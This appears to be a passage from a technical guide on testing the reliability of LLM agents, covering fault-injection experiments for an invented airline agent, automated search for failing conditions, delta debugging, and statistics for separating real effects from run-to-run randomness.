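Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* describes a failover system that a chaos experiment could test. When a request to OpenAI fails, the system retries it with the same model on Microsoft's Azure service. If at least 40 percent of OpenAI traffic fails within 60 seconds, the system sends all requests to Azure. A tester could inject failure rates of 35 and 45 percent to check both sides of the threshold. Salesforce reports 99.99 percent availability, which doesn't measure whether the answers are correct.

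### A complete experiment for the airline agent

In this example, the reservation service normally answers within two seconds, and the harness reports a timeout after 30 seconds. The experiment runs in staging with simulated customers who want to move a reservation. The figures are invented.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Steady state | 95% of requests end with the right flight and one charge, and 4% with an accurate handover to a colleague; wrong results are below 0.1% |
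| Hypothesis | If 10% of replies take 40 seconds, the agent will read the reservation before repeating an update and will cause no double charges |
| Fault | The service acts at once, but the injector holds back the reply on 10% of calls, for both reads and updates |
| Groups | 2,000 requests with the fault and 2,000 without, assigned at random over the same two hours, with a separate copy of the service for each group |
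| Metrics | Share of each outcome, charges per request, time taken, calls to the service and model cost |
| Thresholds | No double charges, wrong flights or false claims; handovers at most 5 points above the control group; cost per request at most 1.5 times the control group's |
| Abort rule | Stop if a payment or message leaves staging, if model spending or calls to the service reach three times the control group's, or if the control group falls below 90% correct |
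| Rollback | Turn off the injector, cancel queued retries, wait for delayed replies, save the database for analysis, restore the snapshot and confirm the steady state with 200 clean requests |

Each group needs its own copy of the service because retries in the faulted group could otherwise slow down the control group and hide part of the damage.

A typical run calls the service three times, to read the reservation, update it and read it again. The chance of at least one slow reply is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent, so about 540 of the 2,000 faulted requests will include one. Only about 200 will have a slow first update, which is the case most likely to lead to a double charge. Even if none of those 200 customers pays twice, the true rate of double charges after a slow first update could plausibly be as high as 1.5 percent.

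The abort rule ignores double charges because nobody pays in staging and each double charge is useful evidence. In production, the first double charge should end the experiment. Rolling back by restoring a snapshot would erase other customers' bookings, so the airline would instead have to correct each affected reservation and refund each extra payment.

The team should decide in advance what it will do in response to each result, as Odmark and colleagues did, so that nobody can change the threshold after seeing the data.

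| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| All thresholds met | Add the experiment to the regular tests and consider a production version |
| Wrong results only with the fault | Block the release, fix the cause and repeat the same fault |
| Wrong results in both groups | Block the release and look for a problem unrelated to slow replies |
| Too many handovers, but no wrong results | Release only if the call centre can handle the extra work |
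| Cost above the threshold | Cap retries across the harness and the agent, then repeat |
| Abnormal control group, or far fewer than 200 slow updates | Discard the result and repair the setup |

A second version should use a delay of 25 seconds, which is below the time limit. Netflix also tests delays shorter and longer than a timeout, because a slow reply can do harm even if it arrives in time. In one of its experiments, an added delay of about 900 milliseconds left every worker thread waiting, so the software rejected new calls.

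If both versions pass, the production experiment could delay every read by 10 seconds for 1 percent of sessions, with another 1 percent as a control group. It would not delay updates, and it would exclude passengers who fly within two days. With about 20 customers in each group, it would serve to check the alarms and the staff's response.

### Repeating the fault after a fix

*AgentCheck* automates the last steps of the procedure on a smaller scale. It records every tool response in a clean run, replays the run with one response altered, and then repeats the altered run with a fix in place. Any call that isn't in the recording goes to the real tool. The clean run uses real tools too, so live tests are meant for read-only or sandboxed servers.

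They tried several fixes on Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest of the five agents they tested. The table shows how many of ten scenarios it passed for each type of fault.

| Injected fault | No fix | Retry | All fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Service error | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Permission refused | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Out-of-date information | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Retrying works so well partly because the injector alters only one response, so the second call reaches a working tool. This is realistic for a brief timeout, but a real permission denial would usually recur. Retrying can't help with out-of-date information, because nothing signals an error. The drop from 10 to 6 on timeouts suggests that fixes can interfere with each other.

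Some of these differences may be due to chance. In the main comparison of the five agents, the same Llama agent passed eight of the ten service-error scenarios without any fix, compared with five here. A filter for malicious instructions also raised that score from five to ten, although it has no obvious connection to service errors.

The developers warn that confirming a fix for one fault in one scenario does not prove that the agent is robust in general. For example, a retry added for flight searches may be unsafe for updates. After any fix, the tester should retest with the original fault, the related faults on the test list and a set of clean requests.

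For agent systems, AWS recommends running chaos experiments at least monthly and blocking a release when they fail. It also recommends quarterly game days, in which staff practise responding to deliberate failures. Teams should block a release when results over many runs miss a set threshold, or when even one run causes a harm such as a double charge.

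## Searching automatically for conditions that make an agent fail

A test list covers only the failures that someone has seen or imagined. The airline's list doesn't include a customer who writes in slang, has five similar bookings and asks for a change while the flight search is slow. A search program can try many such combinations and use the results so far to choose the next one.

### The parts of a search

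A search needs a space of possible settings, a rule for proposing the next one, a score, a validity filter and a budget. For the airline agent, a setting might specify which tool fails, how long its reply takes, how the customer writes and how many other bookings she has.

In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) calculate that eight features with five values each give over 390,000 combinations. Trying them all would take more than 20 days at five seconds per test, or about a year and a half at two minutes per run, which is realistic for an agent.

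In their formal definition, *D* is the space of settings, *F* gives each setting one or more scores, and *O* is an oracle that turns the scores into a verdict:

$$F: D \to \mathbb{R}^m, \qquad O: \mathbb{R}^m \to \{0,1\}, \qquad x \text{ reveals a failure if } O(F(x)) = 1$$

The score should be graded, because pass-or-fail results give a search little guidance when nearly every setting passes. Sorokin and colleagues tested models for unsafe answers using a judge that rated each answer from 0 to 1 during the search, and applied a pass-or-fail judge only afterwards. The airline could use a count of needless repeated calls as its score, since these may show that an agent is close to charging a customer twice.

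The validity filter rejects settings that change the task or make it impossible. The budget must leave enough runs to confirm any failures the search finds.

### Five ways to propose the next setting

| Method | What it needs | What it tends to find |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | A range of values for each feature | Failures that occupy a large part of the space |
| Mutation-based fuzzing | A graded score and many runs | Many failures, often similar to each other |
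| Boundary search | A rule or threshold to test around | Mistakes about where a rule starts to apply |
| Model-proposed cases | A description of the agent or its past failures, and a strict validity filter | Specific, plausible failures, mixed with invalid tasks |
| Diversity-seeking search | A measure of how different two settings are | Fewer failures, but of more kinds |

Plain random sampling can leave gaps. Latin hypercube sampling reduces them by dividing each feature's range into equal bands and drawing once from each band. With ten samples and delays of 0 to 60 seconds, one sample has a delay below 6 seconds, one between 6 and 12, and so on.

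Mutation-based fuzzing makes new tests by changing settings that have already caused trouble. Suppose the airline agent does badly with a slangy message and a slow search, and also with a formal message and six bookings on the account. The program can combine the two to get a slangy message with six bookings, then change the number of bookings to five.

Boundary search works well when only one quantity varies. If the agent copes with a 5-second delay but not a 40-second one, the tester can try the midpoint and keep halving the interval. Six steps narrow a 60-second range to about one second, which takes 48 runs at eight per step. The method assumes that longer delays are never easier for the agent.

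Diversity-seeking search adds a reward for tests that differ from earlier ones. Sorokin and colleagues keep an archive of the failures already found and favour new tests whose wording is far from everything in it. They also regularly replace some passing tests with new random ones. They ran over a million tests on language models, in-car navigation assistants and assistants that control functions such as windows and heating. Guided search found substantially more failures than random or combinatorial testing in nearly all configurations. With the diversity reward, it found fewer failures but more types of failure.

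### What a comparison of fuzzers shows

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared five fuzzing methods with random testing. The agents were controllers, not language models, trained by trial and error to drive a toy car up a hill, walk a two-legged robot over rough ground, and drive in a traffic simulator. Each method had 12 hours, and the researchers repeated every experiment five times. They counted a crash only if a second, independently trained controller could complete the same task.

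| Method | Robot: crashes | Robot: share of tests | Driving: crashes | Driving: share of tests | Driving: kinds of crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8,026 | 1.8% | 157 | 6.6% | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 3.3% | 291 | 15.2% | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 7,330 | 5.6% | 195 | 9.0% | 4.2 |
| CureFuzz | 1,000 | 1.1% | 140 | 6.3% | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 1,050 | 1.0% | 188 | 7.9% | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 1.3% | 77 | 3.8% | 8.4 |

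MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but those in the driving simulator fell into only two clusters of similar behaviour. Random testing beat most of the purpose-built methods on the robot, largely because it spends no time choosing the next test. Random testing ran about 445,000 tests, while SeqDivFuzz ran about 7,400.

That advantage would mostly disappear for a language-model agent, where each run takes minutes and costs money, so the time spent choosing a test hardly matters. The share of tests that reveal a failure is then a better guide than the total, and QDFuzz has the higher share on the robot. The driving results are less certain because the standard deviation between repeats was 55 percent of the mean count for MDPFuzz and 68 percent for QDFuzz.

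The methods found crashes from almost entirely different starting conditions, which is a reason to use more than one. It also means that fixing the failures one method finds may not fix those found by the others. After Kang and colleagues retrained the robot's controller on crashes found by CureFuzz, random testing found 6,502 crashes, up from 4,399.

### AIProbe: agent errors and impossible environments

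*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes AIProbe, which uses a planner as its validity filter. AIProbe generates settings by Latin hypercube sampling, and the planner searches for any sequence of actions that completes the task, without using any information about the agent. When the agent fails, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent if the planner succeeds and to the environment if no solution exists.

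In one test, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on lava. On average, 6,815 of 10,000 generated grids had no safe path, and the agent solved all the others. Without a planner to identify the unsolvable grids, a tester would have reported a 68 percent failure rate for an agent that made no mistakes. When the researchers removed the information about lava from the agent's model of the grid, it failed on about 2,140 of the solvable grids.

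The planner has to finish its search and needs actions to have predictable effects. In the game Flappy Bird, it ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 settings. It couldn't classify any of the walking robot's failures, because the physics simulator isn't fully deterministic. A planner could handle the airline's database and tools, but not a simulated customer who answers differently each time.

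Mehta and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to propose settings in which the agents would probably fail. In an aircraft collision simulator, its proposals produced 4,890 failures, far more than sampling did (the paper gives both 54 and 483 for sampling), but covered only about one-eightieth as much of the space. On the lava grids, GPT-4o's proposals caused 8,793 failures, compared with 6,815 from sampling. These totals include impossible tasks, and the agent had solved every solvable grid in the sampled set, so the extra failures probably came mostly from grids with no safe path, which a model can easily propose when asked for hard cases.

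### AdaT²: boundaries in a conversation

*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies boundary search to agents that follow written policies. In its airline example, all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class. A customer with two business-class flights may move both to economy but not just one, so a test of the rule has the customer ask to move only the first.

The testing program has access only to the conversation. A language model first talks to the agent in 24 exploratory sessions, and another pass extracts policy statements from the agent's replies. The program then combines a statement with one of 91 instructions for changing a test, such as "omit one required input". In the retail tasks, 126 statements and 91 instructions give 11,466 pairs, and a run can try at most 400 of them.

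To choose a pair, the program takes the statement least like those it has already used. It then picks an instruction with a bandit algorithm, which balances instructions that have worked well against those it has rarely tried. In the airline tasks, writing 50 tests this way took 52 attempts on average, compared with about 75 when the program chose pairs at random. About the same share of tests were valid with both methods.

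The algorithm gives an instruction full credit when the agent passes the resulting test and none when it fails, because a failure may mean that the test itself is faulty. AdaT² therefore searches for valid tests rather than failures. Its four test suites contained 1,176 tests. The valid ones were run once each and produced 15 fail verdicts, and a human expert confirmed that the agent was at fault in 12.

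Such suites are more useful for detecting later changes. Lin and colleagues planted eight policy faults in the airline agent and eight in the retail agent. AdaT² detected all eight in the airline agent and four in the retail agent. An earlier method, AgentEval, detected five and two respectively, but with less than a third as many tests. Both methods depend on the agent behaving correctly during exploration. If the airline agent always told customers that they could change basic economy tickets, AdaT² could record that mistake as the expected behaviour.

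### ProbeAgent: testing the suspected cause

A failed run rarely shows whether the agent has a general weakness or just had trouble with that task. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by building new tasks around a suspected cause of the failure.

The search starts from 14 tasks in 10 benchmarks. A language model turns each into new executable tests, changing the setting or the practical demands but keeping the question and the required outcome. A test counts only if the reference solution passes, an agent that does nothing fails, and the same language model, reviewing the test in a separate session, finds no flaw in the instructions or the checker. In 1,451 rounds of building, 349 candidates failed the checks with the reference solution and the do-nothing agent, and another 638 failed the review. The most common flaw was a shortcut that let an agent pass without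 doing the intended work.

When the agent fails, a model explains what the agent did wrong or omitted, when this happened, what condition triggered it, and what the agent should have done. Suppose an agent adds up figures from a spreadsheet but stops before saving the report. The suspected trigger is that the task requires a saved file after a calculation. ProbeAgent then builds three sibling tasks that keep this requirement but change everything else. One might ask the agent to query a database and save the result to a file.

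The same agent runs each sibling three times, and the error counts as recurring in that sibling if it appears in any run. ProbeAgent classifies the error as agent behaviour if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the siblings, and as specific to the task if it recurs in none. The program alternates between testing siblings and exploring the kinds of task it has covered least.

The search covered 22 combinations of model and harness and built 347 environments, which yielded 1,244 explained failures. At three runs per environment, that is more failures than runs, because one run can contain several errors. Only 119 of 239 proposed explanations reached sibling testing in the part of the study that tracked them:

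| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Recurred in no sibling | 48 |
| Recurred in fewer than two-thirds of siblings | 26 |
| Recurred in at least two-thirds | 20 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

A convincing explanation of one failed run is therefore weak evidence of a general fault. But recurrence doesn't confirm the trigger either, because every sibling ProbeAgent builds contains the trigger. Suppose an agent forgets to save its work in 20 percent of runs on any task. The error will appear in at least one of three runs of a task 49 percent of the time, so it will meet the two-thirds rule on three siblings about 48 percent of the time, whatever the supposed trigger is. A fairer test would add matched tasks that lack the trigger and compare how often the error occurs in each set.

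Some of the tests are also flawed. Huang and colleagues manually checked 20 environments and found that six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format.

### Failures that appear by chance

Suppose an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time in every setting. The probability that it fails three runs out of three in a given setting is 0.2³ = 0.008. A search that runs each of 1,000 settings three times and reports those where every run fails will therefore report about eight, even though the agent is no more likely to fail in those settings than in the others. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the search will report about 125.

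Fresh runs remove most of these false discoveries. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 settings really do make the agent fail 90 percent of the time, and the tester reruns every candidate five times, keeping those that fail at least four:

| Stage | Ordinary settings (990) | Harmful settings (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Fail all three search runs | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Also fail at least four of five fresh runs | 0.05 | 6.7 |

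Confirming the reported conditions reduces the share that are false from more than half to almost none. Confirmation takes about 75 runs, while the search takes about 1,250 even if it abandons a setting at the first success.

The search still misses some harmful settings because the agent happened to succeed in one run. Sending every setting where the agent fails two of three runs to confirmation would raise the expected number of real discoveries from 6.7 to 8.9, with 0.7 false ones. It would also require about 560 confirmation runs.

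The tester must leave the original three runs out of the confirmation, because the setting was selected for failing them. An ordinary setting with a 20 percent failure rate that failed all three by chance will fail one of the next five on average. Pooling the eight runs would then give four failures, an apparent failure rate of 50 percent.

Adaptive searches can make the problem of chance failures worse, because a program that mutates the settings where the agent did worst will use runs on variations of a setting that failed by chance. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) cites a study of driving simulators in which rerunning the tests materially changed both the scores that guided the search and the number of failures it found. Confirming a failure shows that the setting is bad for the agent, but attributing the failure to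 the changes in the setting also requires a comparison with runs of the same task without the changes.

### Minimising a failing setting

A setting confirmed to make an agent fail may contain eight changes when only two are needed. Delta debugging removes the others by repeatedly testing smaller sets of changes and keeping any that still make the agent fail. It stops when no single change can be removed without the failure disappearing. The remaining set is called 1-minimal, though a smaller set that causes the failure may still exist.

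Suppose the airline agent charges a customer twice when eight changes are present: slang, a long story, renamed fields, reordered records, a slow search, a timeout after the update, a read error and an extra flight.

1. The first four changes alone rarely cause the failure, but the last four usually do. The tester keeps the last four.
2. Neither half of those four causes it alone, so the tester tries removing one change at a time.
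3. The failure survives without the slow search or the extra flight. It disappears without the timeout or the read error.

The cause is the combination of the timeout and the read error, as in entry 9 of the airline's list.

These steps involve eight decisions. If the failure occurs in 90 percent of runs when both causes are present and in 20 percent otherwise, basing each decision on a single run gets all eight right only 24 percent of the time. Using eight runs per decision, and requiring at least five failures to conclude that both causes are present, raises this to about 93 percent but takes 64 runs.

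Valle and colleagues automatically reduce failing tests for lifts, a wheeled robot and a robot arm controlled by a model that takes images and instructions. They run each reduced test several times and accept it only if it reproduces the same class of failure often enough and with suitable characteristics. The reduced tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, which the researchers attribute to removing steps that added random variation. They don't claim the reduced tests are 1-minimal, because repeated runs can lead to different reductions.

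Classical delta debugging also assumes monotonicity, which *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) defines as the property that adding changes to a failing set never removes the failure. Agents can break this assumption. For example, an extra error message might prompt the airline agent to reread the reservation and avoid the double charge. If one half of a failing set passes, the tester therefore can't assume that every part of that half is harmless.

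### Grouping duplicates

A search can find the same double charge under 40 different wordings. Minimising each case makes duplicates easier to recognise because it removes the irrelevant wording. The tester can then group cases by the wrong change in the database and the step where the agent went wrong.

ProbeAgent groups failures by the similarity of their explanations and uses a language model to decide unclear pairs. The 1,244 failures it grouped formed 565 groups, 361 of which contained a single failure, and it produced a distinguishing description for 536 of the 565. A stricter similarity setting gave 659 groups from the same failures. In a smaller set of 961 failures, linking pairs without checking the whole group merged too many, putting 650 into one group. The number of "distinct failure modes" therefore depends partly on how the tester groups the failures.

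### Why a failure count is not a failure rate

A search chooses settings because they are likely to cause failure, so they don't represent ordinary use. If condition *s* makes up a share $w_s$ of real requests and the agent fails on a share $f_s$ of them, the failure rate in use is

$$\sum_s w_s f_s$$

Suppose late payment confirmations affect 0.1 percent of the airline's requests, and the agent fails on half of these and on 2 percent of the others. If a search uses 60 percent of its runs to test late confirmations, 31 percent of its runs will fail, compared with about 2 percent of customers' requests.

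Failure counts from adaptive searches are also a poor way to compare agents, because each agent faces different tests and the search can go further for some than for others. ProbeAgent's search found 87 failures with Kimi K3, and only four of the 22 configurations had more. But when Huang and colleagues ran the configurations on the same five environments, Kimi K3 had the lowest failure rate, at 22 percent. That rate comes from 18 runs, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 9 to 45 percent, and the researchers had picked environments where the agents' failure rates differed. It is a fairer basis for comparison than the counts, but it doesn't estimate how often Kimi K3 fails in use.

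## Separating the effect of a change from run-to-run randomness

An agent that fails after a field is renamed might have failed anyway, so a tester who runs each version of the task only once can't tell whether the renaming caused the failure.

### How often identical runs disagree

Let an agent succeed on a task with probability *p*, independently on each run. Two identical runs disagree if one succeeds and the other fails:

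$$P(\text{disagree}) = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* = 0.8, two independent runs give different results with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, even though nothing has changed.

Many testers look only at tasks that the agent passed before the change, because only those can break. But if the agent passes each task with probability *p* = 0.8, a task that passed once still has a 20 percent chance of failing the next run. Out of 100 tasks, about 80 pass the first time and 16 of those fail on the repeat. A tester who renamed a field between the two runs would report that the rename broke 16 tasks, even if it had no effect.

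Now suppose the renaming does some harm and lowers the success rate to *q* = 0.7. The chance of disagreement becomes

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = 0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.38$$

| | Nothing changed | Success lowered to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the second run | 80% | 70% |
| Two runs disagree | 32% | 38% |
| Second run fails after a clean pass | 20% | 30% |

A ten-point loss raises disagreement by only six points, and two-thirds of the apparent breakages would have happened anyway.

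These figures assume that every task has the same success rate. If the agent always solves half of the tasks and solves each of the others 60 percent of the time, its average is still 80 percent, but two identical runs disagree on only 24 percent of tasks. The tester therefore can't calculate the expected disagreement from the clean score and has to measure it with a rerun control, which is a second set of clean runs compared with the first set in exactly the same way as the altered runs.

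Xu and colleagues' AgentPerturb experiments had no control for run-to-run randomness, so a difference between the two runs in any single pair may be due to chance.

### How much agents vary

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. They tested three open models in two harnesses at two settings for randomness, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task, for 60,000 trajectories in total. The gap between the lowest and highest of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination.

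The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points on 500 tasks. If tasks succeed or fail independently within a run, two runs with the same setup would have different outcomes on about 22 percent of the tasks (2 × 500 × 0.015²). On a set of 25 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be 6.7 points.

Setting the temperature to 0, which removes deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words, did not make the runs identical. The spread between runs stayed the same or grew, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still change some of the model's outputs. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same 93 tokens before one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while in the second it explored more of the code and succeeded. Temperature 0 also lowered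 one model's success rate from 31.4 to 20.4 percent, so results at that setting would be a poor guide to how the same agent performs at its usual one.

To detect a true difference Δ between two agents when scores have a standard deviation σ, each agent needs about

$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs of the whole benchmark. The constants give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

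| Difference | Lowest spread (σ = 0.7) | Median (σ = 1.5) | Highest (σ = 1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |

Nine runs of 500 tasks produce 4,500 trajectories per agent. The calculation also treats the tasks as fixed, so it shows how to establish a difference on these 500 tasks, not on software repair in general.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (*Identical Runs, Different Results*, September 2026) studied a single task, in which coding agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each resulting program on a million flights that no agent had seen. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Their 584 runs include six agent-model pairings, each run 52 times under fixed settings.

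The standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was typically 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When the researchers compared two pairings on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of all possible draws. Telling the observed agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Switching to a larger model had an effect seven times its standard error, yet the smaller model still scored higher in 28 percent of comparisons between single runs.

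Short tasks can be far more stable. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, gave three models 150 requests that each needed only a set of function calls, with no environment to act in. Over ten runs at temperature 0, the result changed at least once for 0.7 to 2.7 percent of the requests. Small changes to the prompt left average accuracy almost the same but changed which requests passed.

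The paper reports that prompt changes cause 11 to 58 times as much variation as reruns, but it measures the first by the spread of individual results and the second by the spread of whole-benchmark scores. When both are measured by individual results, the ratio is about 1 for one model, 1.7 for another and 4.5 for the third. For the first model, rewording the prompt changed no more results than rerunning it did.

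### A computer-use study with a rerun control

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, included a control when they tested whether cosmetic changes to a desktop affect agents. They used tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work. For the baseline, each agent did every task three times on the same desktop. For the altered condition, the researchers kept the first of these runs and added one run on each of two changed desktops. Both changed desktops had different cursor sizes, icons, dock positions and time zones, and one also had a different wallpaper.

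They then counted the tasks that an agent solved in all three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 20 fewer on balance in the altered condition, a statistically significant drop. GPT-5 solved ten fewer and Kimi K2.5 one fewer, but neither drop was significant.

The published pass^1 and pass^3 figures show what a tester would have concluded without the control. The table estimates how many tasks passed the first run but failed at least one of the next two, assuming the first run scored close to the baseline average.

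| Model | Two more runs, same desktop | Two runs, changed desktops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 28% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 30% |

Once we account for the second column, there is no sign that cosmetic changes harmed Kimi, which would otherwise look like the model they harm most.

Sharing the first run between conditions makes the effect on the average score look smaller. Claude's average fell by 2.7 points over three runs, but only two of them used a changed desktop, so the drop per changed run was about 4 points. It is also doubtful that changing the time zone counts as a cosmetic change, since it can alter the date that an agent sees.

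The researchers also removed randomness from three smaller models by setting the temperature to 0 and using software whose output does not depend on how requests are batched. Two of the models became more reliable and one became less so. For all three, the number of tasks solved in every run was still lower than the average number solved per run, so repeated runs were still needed with deterministic models.

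### Designing the comparison

The clean and altered conditions should use the same tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the standard error of a difference between two scores on matched tasks:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\text{Corr}(s_A, s_B)}$$

If two scores on the same set of tasks each have a standard error of 5 points, and the correlation between their task results is 0.7, the standard error of the difference is 3.9 points. With separate sets of tasks, it would be 7.1 points.

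Each task also needs several runs in each condition. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which is the variation between reruns of the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating a task is the only way to measure prediction noise, and it reduces that noise but not data noise.

A design that needs fewer runs repeats only the clean condition. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments that ran each baseline three times to estimate its spread, then judged many single runs of changed agents against it. This assumes that the change doesn't affect the spread, but a perturbation may. Three runs also give a very rough estimate, since the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the observed value.

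The tester should mix clean and altered runs in random order. If all the clean runs happen on Monday and all the altered ones on Tuesday, an unannounced update by the model's provider will look like an effect of the alteration. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran their two model sizes on consecutive days, so they could not rule out such an update, though a smaller set of overlapping runs had shown a gain of similar size.

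The model, harness and machines must stay the same throughout. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on a coding benchmark in one harness and 55.4 percent in another. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap in scores between the most and least generous computing resources. Terminal-Bench 4.0 followed Anthropic's method, giving tasks enough time and memory that the limits don't affect the scores. Chen and colleagues guard against silent model updates with a program that aborts the experiment if the provider reports a different model version.

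A perturbation needs several variants. If the tester renames `date` only to `departure_day`, the result may depend on that name. Trying `travel_date`, `dep_dt` and a few others shows whether the agent has trouble with renaming in general.

### From raw counts to an interval

Suppose the tester runs 40 airline tasks five times clean, five more times clean as a rerun control, and five times with renamed fields, all in random order. The invented totals are 168, 167 and 143 successes out of 200. For each task, the tester subtracts the number of successes in the first clean set from the number in the other set:

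| Change in successes out of 5 | Rerun control | Renamed fields |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 tasks | 1 task |
| −3 | 0 | 3 |
| −2 | 3 | 6 |
| −1 | 7 | 9 |
| 0 | 20 | 14 |
| +1 | 8 | 5 |
| +2 | 2 | 2 |

Nineteen tasks did worse with renamed fields, but ten did worse in the control, where nothing had changed.

Let $d_t$ be the change for task *t*, as a share of its five runs. The estimated effect is the average over the *T* tasks, and its standard error comes from how much $d_t$ varies between tasks:

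$$\hat D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t, \qquad SE = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{T}}$$

For the renamed fields, the changes add up to −25 successes, so $\hat D$ = −25/200, or −12.5 points. The changes have a standard deviation of 27.4 points, so the standard error is 27.4/√40 = 4.3 points. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors each way, from −21.3 to −3.7. For the control, the effect is −0.5 points and the interval runs from −6.6 to 5.6.

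The tester can also compute the interval by resampling. A program draws 40 tasks at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, keeps all the runs of each drawn task together, and recalculates the average. It repeats this several thousand times, and the interval spans the middle 95 percent of the averages. Resampling individual runs would treat five attempts at one task as if they came from five different tasks.

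Resampling tasks is appropriate when the claim is about airline requests like these in general. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call accuracy on that wider set of requests generalized accuracy, as distinct from accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. A claim about only these 40 tasks has to account only for randomness between runs. If the altered runs vary as much as the clean ones, its margin of error is about 6 points instead of 9.

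The same spread, $s_d$, determines how many tasks a test needs. With five runs per condition, a test needs about $7.84\,s_d^2/\Delta^2$ tasks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect Δ, which is 59 tasks for an effect of 10 points and 236 for 5 points. With the 26 sound airline tasks in τ-bench, a test would reliably detect only a loss of about 15 points or more.

### McNemar's test and its limits

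McNemar's test is a common choice when each task has one pass-or-fail result in each condition. If *b* tasks go from failing to passing and *c* go from passing to failing, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. Ordinary randomness moves tasks in both directions equally often, so the test works even with a single run per condition. It breaks down if the tester keeps only tasks that passed clean. Then *b* is always zero, and the 16 chance failures in the earlier example would give χ² = 16, apparently strong evidence of harm.

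With repeated runs, McNemar's test needs a single result for each task, such as whether the agent succeeded every time. Suppose that, with renamed fields, 11 of the 40 tasks no longer succeed in all five runs and 4 others start to. The statistic is (11 − 4)²/(11 + 4) = 3.3, which is not significant, although the interval from the same runs excludes zero. The test also ignores a task that falls from four successes to one, because the agent did not succeed every time in either case. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore also use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in success counts by size.

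McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tested models that locate items on a screen and found that changing the visual style altered 698 of 4,680 predictions, 378 for the worse and 320 for the better. McNemar's formula gives 4.8 for these totals, which is significant, but the paper reports no distinguishable net change. The totals combine several models and ways of phrasing the query, and results for the same screen can be correlated, so treating each prediction as independent may overstate the evidence for a change.

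### A mixed model for tasks and variants

When a perturbation has several variants, a mixed model can estimate how much the effect depends on the task and how much on the variant. For task *t* and variant *j*, one such model is

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{success}) = \beta_0 + u_t + x\,(\beta + s_t + v_j)$$

where *x* is 1 for altered runs and 0 for clean ones. The term $u_t$ is how easy the task is, β is the average effect of the perturbation, $s_t$ is the task's extra sensitivity to it, and $v_j$ is how much better or worse this variant is than the average one. The logit is the logarithm of the odds of success. A value of β that lowers an 80 percent success rate to 70 percent would lower 95 percent only to 92, which allows for the small room that easy tasks have to vary.

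Average scores can hide differences in how results vary. NIST's *New Report* describes two sets of questions on which the tested models scored about 83 percent. On one set, results were more consistent when the same question was repeated, while on the other they varied less between questions.

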